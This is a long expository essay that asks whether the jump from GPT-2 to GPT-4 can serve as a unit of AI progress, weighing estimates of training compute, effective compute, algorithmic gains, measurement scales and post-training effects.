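# Whether the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is a well-defined unit of AI progress

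## The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and what a unit of measurement requires

GPT-2 and GPT-4 are language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released GPT-4 in March 2023. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often treat the difference in ability between the two as a unit of progress. They ask when another jump of that size will come, or what a system one such jump beyond GPT-4 could do. Those questions have answers only if the gap has a definite size, as a kilometre or a degree of temperature does, and that is far from obvious.

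### The models and the basic terms

Developers build a model of this kind in two stages. In pre-training, they split a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts each next token better. This produces a base model. In post-training, they train the base model further to turn it into an assistant or a reasoner, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

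Researchers measure the effort behind a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The numbers are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of a hundred. Measures of the result include loss and benchmark scores. Loss is the average error in predicting the next token. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, on that token, and a model that gives it a probability of one has a loss of zero. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can give several models the same test.

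GPT-2 was only pre-trained. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages, more than ten times the parameters and data of its predecessor, GPT. It could continue a prompt with about a page of fairly coherent prose, though this usually took a few tries, and even on familiar subjects such as Brexit only about half its attempts were reasonable. It also repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it got 63% right, against 59% for the best earlier system and over 95% for people. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) focuses on GPT-2's ability to do tasks for which it had no specific training. The model scored 55 on CoQA, a set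 of questions about documents, without using any of the 127,000 training examples, matching or beating three of the four systems in the comparison.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes the models that followed GPT-2 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. GPT-3 (2020) was mainly a larger GPT-2. It stayed coherent over several paragraphs, corrected grammar, did very basic arithmetic and could pick up a simple task from a few examples in its prompt. Businesses found it good enough for some marketing copy. GPT-3.5 (2022) was a much improved version, and the one most people first used in ChatGPT. GPT-4 could write and debug fairly complicated code, solve some hard competition problems in high-school mathematics and do well on most standard school and college exams. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would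 get an A on his midterms by 2029, after GPT-3.5 had got a D on one. GPT-4 got an A two months later.

Aschenbrenner is arguing a case, and he relies largely on examples that impressed people at the time, including a GPT-2 paragraph that was the best of ten tries. The order of the four models is still not in doubt, but forecasters also make a claim about how far apart they are.

### How forecasters use the jump

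Aschenbrenner leans on that distance more heavily than anyone. He calls it "strikingly plausible" that AI systems could take over an AI researcher's job by 2027, and he gets there by expecting another "GPT-2-to-GPT-4-sized qualitative jump" by the end of that year. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. GPT-4 is far more capable than GPT-2. An ordering is enough for this premise, together with agreement that the gap is wide.
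2. Three things produced the gain: more training compute, better algorithms, and what he calls "unhobbling", meaning changes such as post-training and access to tools that let a model use abilities it already has. Compute and algorithms combine into effective compute, the amount of compute that an older method would have needed for the same performance. This premise needs sizes, but only for the inputs.
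3. Models get better predictably with each OOM of effective compute. Here capability itself needs a size, because the forecast works only if "better" means better by a comparable amount each time.
4. From 2023 to the end of 2027 effective compute will grow about as much as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4 (he puts it at roughly 100,000-fold), and unhobbling will continue. Again only the inputs need sizes.
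5. Therefore capability will rise by about as much as it did between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The jump needs a size here, and the same size at two different starting points.
6. A rise of that amount from GPT-4 would plausibly reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system able to do the whole job of an AI researcher or of most people who work at a computer. The jump needs a size for this too, and AGI needs a position on the same scale.

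He supports the third premise by noting that the graphs come out straight. Performance on a set of coding problems, for example, rose steadily across six OOMs of compute when OpenAI plotted it as the mean logarithm of the pass rate. A smooth trend in benchmark scores, he writes, is "usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". But if a researcher picks the axis because the line comes out straight on it, then equal steps in compute give equal steps on the axis by construction. Another axis that ranks the models in the same order would bend the line. The straight line does help forecasters predict a bigger model's score. It doesn't establish whether an OOM of compute added just after GPT-2 increased capability as much as one added just after GPT-4.

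Parts of Situational Awareness can be read as making a weaker forecast that avoids this problem. Aschenbrenner describes the extrapolation as rough and qualitative, warns that the error bars are large, and at one point says only that a second jump should take models "very, very far". A reader can accept that claim on the basis of the first jump alone. But it doesn't settle whether models will fall short of an AI researcher's abilities or exceed them, which is what the forecast was supposed to predict. That prediction requires the jump to be a well-defined unit.

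*Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), by the research institute Epoch AI, makes the same comparison using compute alone. It examines whether limits on electrical power, chip manufacturing, data and communication delays would stop training runs from growing about fourfold a year, and concludes that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. It puts GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ would exceed GPT-4 by the same factor of 10,000 by which GPT-4 exceeds GPT-2. This comparison needs no theory of capability. But the study also suggests that advances "as drastic" as those from GPT-2 to GPT-4 might follow, which does need one. It concedes in a note that the share of progress due to compute becomes less clear once post-training is included.

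The two forecasts give different dates for a second jump because they measure it differently. Epoch AI counts raw compute, which at fourfold growth a year takes about six and a half years to rise 10,000-fold, so its second jump comes around 2030. Aschenbrenner also counts better algorithms and forecasts the jump by the end of 2027. The phrase "the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4" therefore refers to two quantities, a 10,000-fold rise in raw compute and a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute.

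Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) uses a smaller unit, the "GPT level", which is the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord estimates that getting "a boost similar to a GPT level" would take something like a million-fold increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for correct answers. He acknowledges that this is an educated guess. He takes each level to be about 100 times more pre-training compute, so two levels make a factor of 10,000, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure for the full jump. His unit is therefore a quantity of pre-training compute, but the name could lead readers to assume that each level brings about the same improvement.

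### Kinds of scale

Whether the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is a legitimate unit depends on what kind of scale capability sits on. Temperature can be measured on three kinds. Someone who touches three pans can rank them from hottest to coolest but cannot say how much they differ, so touch gives only an ordinal scale. Celsius is an interval scale because its steps are equal, so going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same amount of warming as going from 20 °C to 30 °C. But its zero is only the freezing point of water, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and the ratio is no longer two. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts from absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. The two temperatures are about 293 and 283 kelvin, so the warmer one is hotter by about 3.5%.

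Evenly spaced marks on a scale do not guarantee equal steps in the quantity being measured. Suppose a thermometer's glass tube widens towards the top. The liquid still rises whenever the room gets warmer, so the thermometer ranks temperatures correctly. But a marked degree near the top takes more warming than one near the bottom, and nobody could discover this from the marks alone. They would need another thermometer or a theory of heat. Similarly, a measure of AI capability can rank every model correctly while overstating some gaps between models and understating others.

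Different claims about models require different scales of measurement. Saying that GPT-4 is more capable than GPT-2 requires an ordinal scale. Saying that the next four years will bring a jump of the same size requires an interval scale, because it compares two differences. Saying that one model is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale. An ordinal scale does allow some comparisons of gaps, because a gap is larger than any gap it contains, so the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is bigger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But an ordinal scale is not enough to determine whether the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was bigger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because neither contains the other.

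FLOP is a ratio scale, with a true zero and equal steps, but that doesn't settle whether repeating the jump means adding the same amount of compute or multiplying by the same factor. Adding would take GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 4 × 10²⁵, which is about what Epoch AI estimates Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Multiplying would take it to 2 × 10²⁹. Forecasters always multiply, because performance has tended to improve steadily with each tenfold increase in compute and hardly at all with each fixed amount added. The case for multiplying therefore rests on evidence about capability rather than on the FLOP scale itself.

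### Four tests for a unit

People have measured the jump using compute, loss, benchmark scores, combined indices and comparisons with humans. Any of these measures must meet four conditions to make the jump a unit.

1. The endpoints are fixed. Two people who measure the jump have to start from the same model and finish at the same model.
2. The yardstick reaches both endpoints. If GPT-2 scores no better than guessing on a test, the test shows only that GPT-2 lies somewhere below its range, and if GPT-4 gets nearly everything right, the same problem appears at the top.
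3. The steps are equal. A given distance on the yardstick must stand for the same amount of capability near GPT-2 as near GPT-4 and beyond.
4. The unit can be laid off a second time. A rod that fits only between two particular fence posts measures nothing else, so the yardstick has to go on giving readings for models well past GPT-4.

The fourth test is harder to meet than it looks. Aschenbrenner expects a second jump to saturate every benchmark that existed when he wrote, so none of them could confirm that the second jump was as big as the first. The test of fixed endpoints looks easy, since the names of the two models are well known.

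### Which GPT-2, and which GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-2 as four models in stages through 2019, with the smallest in February and the largest in November, because it was worried about misuse such as fake news and spam. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists their sizes as 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1,558 million parameters. Some older documents give 117 million and 345 million for the two smallest, which OpenAI's notes to the code repository *gpt-2* attribute to a counting error.

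The largest GPT-2 model has about 12.5 times the parameters of the smallest. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens the model trains on, so if all four models processed the same amount of text, their training compute differed by about the same factor, or 1.1 OOMs. That is more than a quarter of the four-OOM jump in Epoch AI's count, and it depends entirely on which GPT-2 model is meant. The choice hardly matters for how credible people find the models' text. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate text from three of the models, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports average credibility scores out of ten of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest, which is about twice the size of the 774-million one.

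Forecasters can settle the starting point of the jump by agreement. They nearly always mean the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, and saying so is enough to specify it.

GPT-4 is a less precise endpoint than GPT-2, because the name covers a base model, the assistant that OpenAI launched in March 2023, and a series of later updates. Aschenbrenner collects figures that show how much these versions differ. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, gave versions of GPT-4 a set of multi-step tasks. The base model completed 5% of them, GPT-4 with its post-training at release completed 20%, and by mid-2024 the figure was nearly 40%. Better tools and surrounding software contributed to that last rise along with further post-training, so not all of it came from changes to the model. On MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, GPT-4 scored 42.5% before release,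 52.9% in early 2023 and about 72% after later updates. Those updates also raised its Elo rating, which a public leaderboard computes from people's choices between two chatbots' answers, by nearly 100 points. A 100-point lead means that people prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

The size of the jump depends on which version of GPT-4 is meant. When MATH appeared in 2021, the best models got about 5% of the problems right, which is probably close enough to use as a rough score for GPT-2. From there, the jump is 37.5 percentage points to the pre-release GPT-4 and 67 points to the updated one, nearly 1.8 times as much. Percentage points on MATH may be a poor measure for other reasons, but no measure can give the jump a fixed size unless both endpoints are fixed.

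GPT-2 was a base model when it was released in 2019, but GPT-4 was not when it was released in 2023. Comparing them as released therefore mixes the effect of a larger pre-training run with that of a kind of training GPT-2 never had. Comparing only base models would avoid this but leave out most of what made GPT-4 useful, as METR's 5% figure suggests. Using GPT-4 as it was at launch, the version most people remember, is more sensible. Aschenbrenner does this openly and lists the move from base model to chatbot as part of the jump. But a forecast that projects only compute, as Epoch AI's does, then covers only some of what changed between 2019 and 2023.

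## Measuring the jump in training compute

Training compute looks like the easiest way to measure the jump. Each training run used a definite number of operations, so the ratio of GPT-4's total to GPT-2's is well defined. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's total, so everyone else has to rely on estimates. Forecasters who also count better algorithms, as Aschenbrenner does, have to express those algorithms as an amount of compute, which is harder.

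### How researchers estimate unpublished compute

Most of the figures forecasters quote come from Epoch AI's database of machine learning models. In AXRP's podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Epoch AI's director says that compiling the database involves a lot of guesswork and "a bit of detective work", because developers rarely report their compute plainly. His staff try to find out which computers a developer used, which chips they contained and how long they ran.

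Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, describes three methods. Epoch AI prefers to count the operations, which it can do when a developer has reported the model's size and the amount of training text. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

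6 × parameters × tokens processed

Meta reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Meta's own figure. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and processed about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

OpenAI has reported neither number for GPT-4, so Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed, and the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, typically 30–50% in a large run. The GPT-4 entry in *Compute-intensive models*, a table from the database, lists 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives a training time of 90 to 100 days. An A100 does at most 312 trillion operations a second in the number format usual for training. At that speed,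 25,000 of them would do 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days. At a third of that speed they would do 2.1 × 10²⁵, the figure in the entry. None of the inputs comes from OpenAI, and the chip count and training time rest on second-hand reports.

When developers reveal almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI infers its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. GPT-4's estimate doesn't depend on this method, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus do. Because these estimates are derived from scores, they can't be used to test whether more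 compute brings higher scores, and Epoch AI tells users to exclude them from such tests.

### The size of the raw jump

Situational Awareness takes its figures from Epoch AI: about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. By these figures, GPT-4 used 2,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, but Aschenbrenner gives 3,000 to 10,000. The difference probably comes from rounding. His table puts the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 at about 2 orders of magnitude (nearer 1.9 unrounded) and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at 1.5 to 2 (1.4 to 2.1 unrounded). The rounded steps add up to 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000 to 10,000.

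Epoch AI's own figures give a somewhat larger jump. It estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval that almost exactly matches Aschenbrenner's range, but its 2024 study of the limits to scaling puts GPT-2's compute at half of Aschenbrenner's figure.

| | Situational Awareness | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (FLOP) | 4 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-4 (FLOP) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵) |
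| Ratio | 2,000 to 10,000 | about 10,000 (4,000 to 22,000) |
| Ratio in OOMs | 3.3 to 4.0 | 4.0 (3.6 to 4.3) |

GPT-2's figure is uncertain because it depends on how many times the model went over its training text. By the formula for counting operations, 2 × 10²¹ FLOP corresponds to about 220 billion tokens and 4 × 10²¹ to about 440 billion. To supply even the smaller number in one pass, GPT-2's 8 million web pages would have to average more than 27,000 tokens, or around 20,000 words, so the model must have gone over the same text many times.

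The database gives two quite different error ranges for GPT-4. Epoch AI labels each estimate by how far off it could be at 90% confidence. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. It marks GPT-4 as Speculative and uses it as the example of that category. Taken literally, the label means that GPT-4 used between 7 × 10²³ FLOP, barely twice GPT-3's total, and 6.5 × 10²⁶. The interval in GPT-4's own entry is far narrower and more believable. At a third of peak speed, 25,000 A100s would perform 7 × 10²³ operations in about three days, so the low end of the wider range is possible only if the reports about GPT-4's hardware or training time are badly wrong.

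Errors in the two compute estimates combine. Suppose that GPT-2's figure deserves the tightest label, a factor of 3 either way, and that GPT-4's has the interval in its entry. If the two errors are independent, the ratio of 10,000 could be anywhere from about 2,500 to 44,000. That is 4 OOMs give or take 0.6, an error of 15%, which is tolerable for a unit that people use to make rough forecasts. OpenAI could remove most of this error by publishing the training compute of both models.

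### Effective compute

Effective compute expresses the gain from better methods in the same units as raw compute. Let L_old(C) be the lowest loss that an older reference method can reach with compute C. The effective compute of a new run with loss L_new is the C for which L_old(C) = L_new. If the new run used 10²⁴ FLOP and the older method would need 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same loss, the new method's gain is a factor of 10.

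Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate how fast this gain has grown. They start from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The other two terms are errors that shrink as the model and its dataset grow, and researchers find A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to real models. Ho and colleagues let both errors shrink with time as well, to stand for better methods:

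L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−at) + (B / D^β) · e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b set the pace of improvement. A model with N parameters at time t has the same size-related error as a reference-date model with N · e^(at/α) parameters, and Ho and colleagues call that number the later model's effective size. By the same reasoning, effective data is D · e^(bt/β). Because compute is about 6ND, effective compute is about six times the product of effective size and effective data. Its growth rate is therefore the sum of their growth rates. For instance, if effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

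To fit the formula, the researchers gathered test results for more than 400 language models on two collections of Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, another standard collection. About 230 of them, spanning 2012 to 2023, came with enough detail to use. The researchers tested around 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar estimate of 7.8 months, but with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

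Halving times compound, so an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months covers a wide range of gains over the four years between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-4. The gain is about 50-fold with a halving time of 8.4 months, 10-fold at 14.3 months, and 1,600-fold at 4.5 months. The data can't narrow the interval much further, partly because better methods and bigger runs tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also doesn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text.

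The share of progress attributed to algorithms depends on how it is measured. Extrapolating their trend from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimate a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms and about a million-fold rise in physical compute. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms supply about two-fifths of the growth in effective compute. The researchers also divided up the fall in loss using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this method, algorithms account for 5–40% of the fall. Their share is about 7% between a 2018 language model and GPT-3, a period that includes the first half of the jump.

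### Adding the parts together

Aschenbrenner estimates the jump at 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute, a factor of about 32,000 to 1,000,000. He starts with 3.5 to 4 OOMs of raw compute, which rounds the estimates above, and adds 1 to 2 OOMs for algorithms.

He gets the 2 OOMs at the top of the algorithmic range by applying a trend of about half an OOM a year, taken from Epoch AI's work, to the four years between the two releases. But GPT-3 was largely a scaled-up GPT-2, and OpenAI has said it finished pre-training GPT-4 in 2022. That leaves perhaps two years of algorithmic progress, or 1 OOM.

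Aschenbrenner uses prices as a rough cross-check. GPT-4 cost about the same to use at launch as GPT-3 had, and the cost of running a model rises roughly with its number of parameters. Under the scaling laws that developers now follow, parameters should grow by half as many OOMs as effective compute. If the price didn't rise, better algorithms must have offset the growth in parameters, so they would account for about half of the growth in effective compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Since raw compute grew by 1.5 to 2 OOMs, algorithms would have added about the same again, which supports the upper part of his range. Aschenbrenner rightly calls the calculation naive, since OpenAI sets its own prices and may have found ways to make models cheaper to run that did not make training more efficient.

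His range for algorithms is narrower than the range his evidence supports. Using the two ends of Ho and colleagues' interval for the halving time, algorithmic progress gives a 3-fold to 40-fold gain over two years and a 10-fold to 1,600-fold gain over four. If either span might be the right one, algorithms added between 0.5 and 3.2 OOMs, and the whole jump is between 4 and about 7 OOMs.

Even the 30-fold range that Aschenbrenner accepts makes the unit imprecise. His best guess for growth after GPT-4 is 100,000-fold (5 OOMs), within a range of 3 to 6 OOMs. If the first jump was 6 OOMs, the low forecast amounts to half a jump. If it was 4.5, the high forecast amounts to one and a third jumps. The uncertainty is a bit smaller than this suggests, because the first jump and the forecast both depend on the same trend in algorithms. If that trend was really faster than half an OOM a year, both should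 be larger.

### Why the gain from algorithms may not be one number

Adding OOMs in this way assumes that a better algorithm saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues build this assumption into their formula, since its time terms do not depend on model size, but they warn against relying on it. They never saw a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, in their data. Some improvements may stop helping as models grow, and others may do little for small models.

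Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption by trying to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain from individual innovations. In a small transformer, the type of network behind every GPT model, they swapped modern components for older ones, such as the methods for encoding word order or normalising the numbers inside the network. Most of the modern components saved less than a factor of two. With the improvements combined, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before transformers, although multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 21.7. Counting OOMs by adding up published gains can therefore overstate the total. Even with generous allowances from other studies for better text, better tokenisation and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part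 of the network for each token, the gain at small scale was about 76-fold.

Next they trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. After subtracting the part of the loss that scaling can't remove, they found that the transformer's loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's in proportion to C^(−0.067), where C is training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every OOM of compute. In the experiments the advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. The researchers estimated it at 77-fold for the compute budgets of 2017.

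They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget their trend gives for a notable model in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better division of compute between parameters and data contributes 3.7, and the remaining innovations contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360. Measured in orders of magnitude, about 88% of that comes from the first two changes, whose benefit depends on scale.

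That total is uncertain because it extrapolates five OOMs beyond the largest experiments, which used around 10¹⁷ FLOP. When the researchers varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They may also have failed to find the best settings for large LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale. Their evidence that gains depend on scale is stronger than their evidence for any particular total, because the advantage grew several-fold within the range they measured.

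Part of this problem disappears for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, because both models are transformers and so the 352-fold gain isn't part of it. The remaining gains, 3.7-fold and 2.6-fold, multiply to about 10, which agrees with Aschenbrenner's lower figure of 1 OOM. Gundlach and colleagues also found nearly the same exponent for an old-style transformer (0.089) as for a modern one (0.093). By the same arithmetic as before, a difference that small would change the gain by only about 1.5-fold over four OOMs of compute.

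The better division of compute between parameters and data is harder to dismiss. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, in work known as Chinchilla after their model, found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute this change saves, which gives a factor of about 2 for a run of GPT-2's size and more than 40 for one of GPT-4's size. The jump would therefore be much larger if measured by how much compute GPT-2's methods would need to match GPT-4 than if measured by how little compute GPT-4's methods would need to match GPT-2, and neither measure is wrong.

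The factor of 40 is probably too high. The formula assumes that developers followed the 2020 recommendation exactly, which would have given GPT-3 about 500 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. Ho and colleagues estimate that the same change reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models at the time. With that estimate, the two sizes of the jump would differ by only a small factor.

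The choice of reference can also determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, all built the same way. Their algorithmic gain appears to grow 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, which falls further behind at each new scale, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer. Estimates of the transformer's own gain vary similarly. Ho and colleagues find a factor of 7 on their text collections and cite an earlier result of 61 for translating English into French.

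The gain in effective compute is sometimes undefined. If the old method levels off at a loss of 2.0 and the new one reaches 1.9, no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one. More compute also can't close some gaps in ability. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens at once, and GPT-4 up to 32,000 at its release. Training GPT-3 for longer would have lowered its loss but would never have let it answer a question about a passage 20,000 tokens back. GPT-4 can also accept images, which GPT-2 could not do at any scale. Effective compute either leaves out such differences or makes them infinite, so it can only measure the part of the jump that an older model could in principle have covered by scaling up.

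### The jump in years

Forecasters usually turn the jump into a date by dividing it by a yearly growth rate. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the growth of effective compute at about 1.2 OOMs a year. At that rate, a jump of 4.5 to 6 OOMs takes 3.75 to 5 years, so a second jump counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would end between December 2026 and March 2028. Aschenbrenner's rates of half an OOM a year each for compute and algorithms add up to 1 OOM a year, which moves the window to between September 2027 and March 2029. The difference of 0.2 OOMs in the yearly rate shifts the date by about a year, and the uncertain size of the jump leaves a range of more than a year at either rate.

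The time the first jump took, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, is a poor guide to how long the second will take. GPT-3 used about 75 times as much compute as GPT-2 and appeared a little over a year later, whereas the usual trend would have taken nearly four years to produce that increase. Aschenbrenner attributes this to an overhang, because GPT-2 was a fairly small experiment that OpenAI could scale up quickly by filling a data centre it could already have used. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took almost three years, and compute grew at roughly the usual pace. The second jump has no such overhang because GPT-4 was already near the limit of what its developer could afford.

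Data centre capacity provides a check on the pace of growth since GPT-4. Lee estimated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 training runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took, and that by the end of 2027 the company's Wisconsin site could do more than 225 a month. A single run that used the whole Wisconsin site for 90 to 100 days would use about 700 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.8 OOMs. That is within the 2 to 3 OOMs of raw compute that Aschenbrenner expected by then. Adding his best guess of 2 OOMs from algorithms gives 4.8 OOMs of growth in effective compute since GPT-4, which would be enough for a second jump if the first was 4.5 OOMs, but well short if it was 6.

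## Post-training, data and tools changed along with scale

Training compute, even adjusted for better algorithms, leaves out much of what separates GPT-4 from GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on different text, trained it further on people's judgements of its answers, and built it to read longer prompts and accept images. Users had also learned to prompt models better, and programmers soon connected GPT-4 to other software. These changes came in the same four years as the 10,000-fold rise in training compute. If the jump is a unit of progress, it includes these changes, and their size matters too.

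### What changed besides compute

OpenAI has confirmed only some of the changes, so outsiders have to infer the rest. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI pre-trained the model on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned it with human feedback. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld nearly all other details, including the training method and how it built the dataset.

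| Change since GPT-2 | On record | Left to inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Internet and licensed text, nearly all from before September 2021, with some maths problems added | The amount of text, its quality and the share of computer code |
| Human feedback | OpenAI applied it to GPT-4 after pre-training | How much OpenAI used, and how its method had changed since 2022 |
| Worked steps | OpenAI prompted GPT-4 to reason before answering maths and multiple-choice exam questions | How much this added to each score |
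| Prompt length | 32,000 tokens at release, against 2,000 for GPT-3 | How OpenAI extended it |
| Images | GPT-4 accepts them, and OpenAI gives exam scores with and without them | What training on images added elsewhere |
| Tools | ChatGPT gained plug-ins, a web browser and the ability to run code | How much of any later improvement came from them |

The share of code in GPT-4's training data is an important unknown. GPT-4 solved 67.0% of HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5. It must have trained on a good deal of code to do that, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from more code and how much from a larger training run.

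OpenAI added problems from the training sets of two maths benchmarks, MATH and GSM-8K (a collection of grade-school word problems), to GPT-4's pre-training text, where they made up a tiny fraction of the total. GPT-4 then scored 92.0% on GSM-8K, against 57.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI recommends reading GPT-4's score as something between ordinary performance and the result of tuning a model for the test. It also lists a prompt with worked steps for GPT-4 and an ordinary one for GPT-3.5. The 35-point gap therefore reflects practice problems and a better prompt as well as a larger training run.

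Images made less difference to GPT-4's exam scores than one might expect. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions that had pictures, once with each picture and once with a meaningless file name in its place. With pictures, its score on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, rose from 157 to 163, or from about the 62nd percentile to the 80th. It did slightly better without pictures on a chemistry olympiad paper, and its bar exam score didn't change.

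### Experiments that hold pre-training fixed

The best evidence on what post-training adds comes from experiments in which the pre-trained model stays the same. A year before GPT-4's release, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and turned them into a series called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had chosen with a screening test, supplied the human judgement. The training went as follows:

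1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A separate reward model learned from about 33,000 such prompts to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The model from the first step answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The researchers mixed in some ordinary next-token prediction so that it would keep its other skills.

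Contractors then compared answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Feedback training used much less compute than pre-training. The reinforcement-learning stage for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. That stage still used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than either Epoch AI or Aschenbrenner estimates for GPT-2's whole training run.

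How much model size feedback training could make up for depends on what the raters were judging. GPT-3 often continued a prompt instead of answering it. Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced ideas for three other stories. Feedback training largely fixed this, and people will usually prefer a small model that attempts a task to a large one that doesn't.

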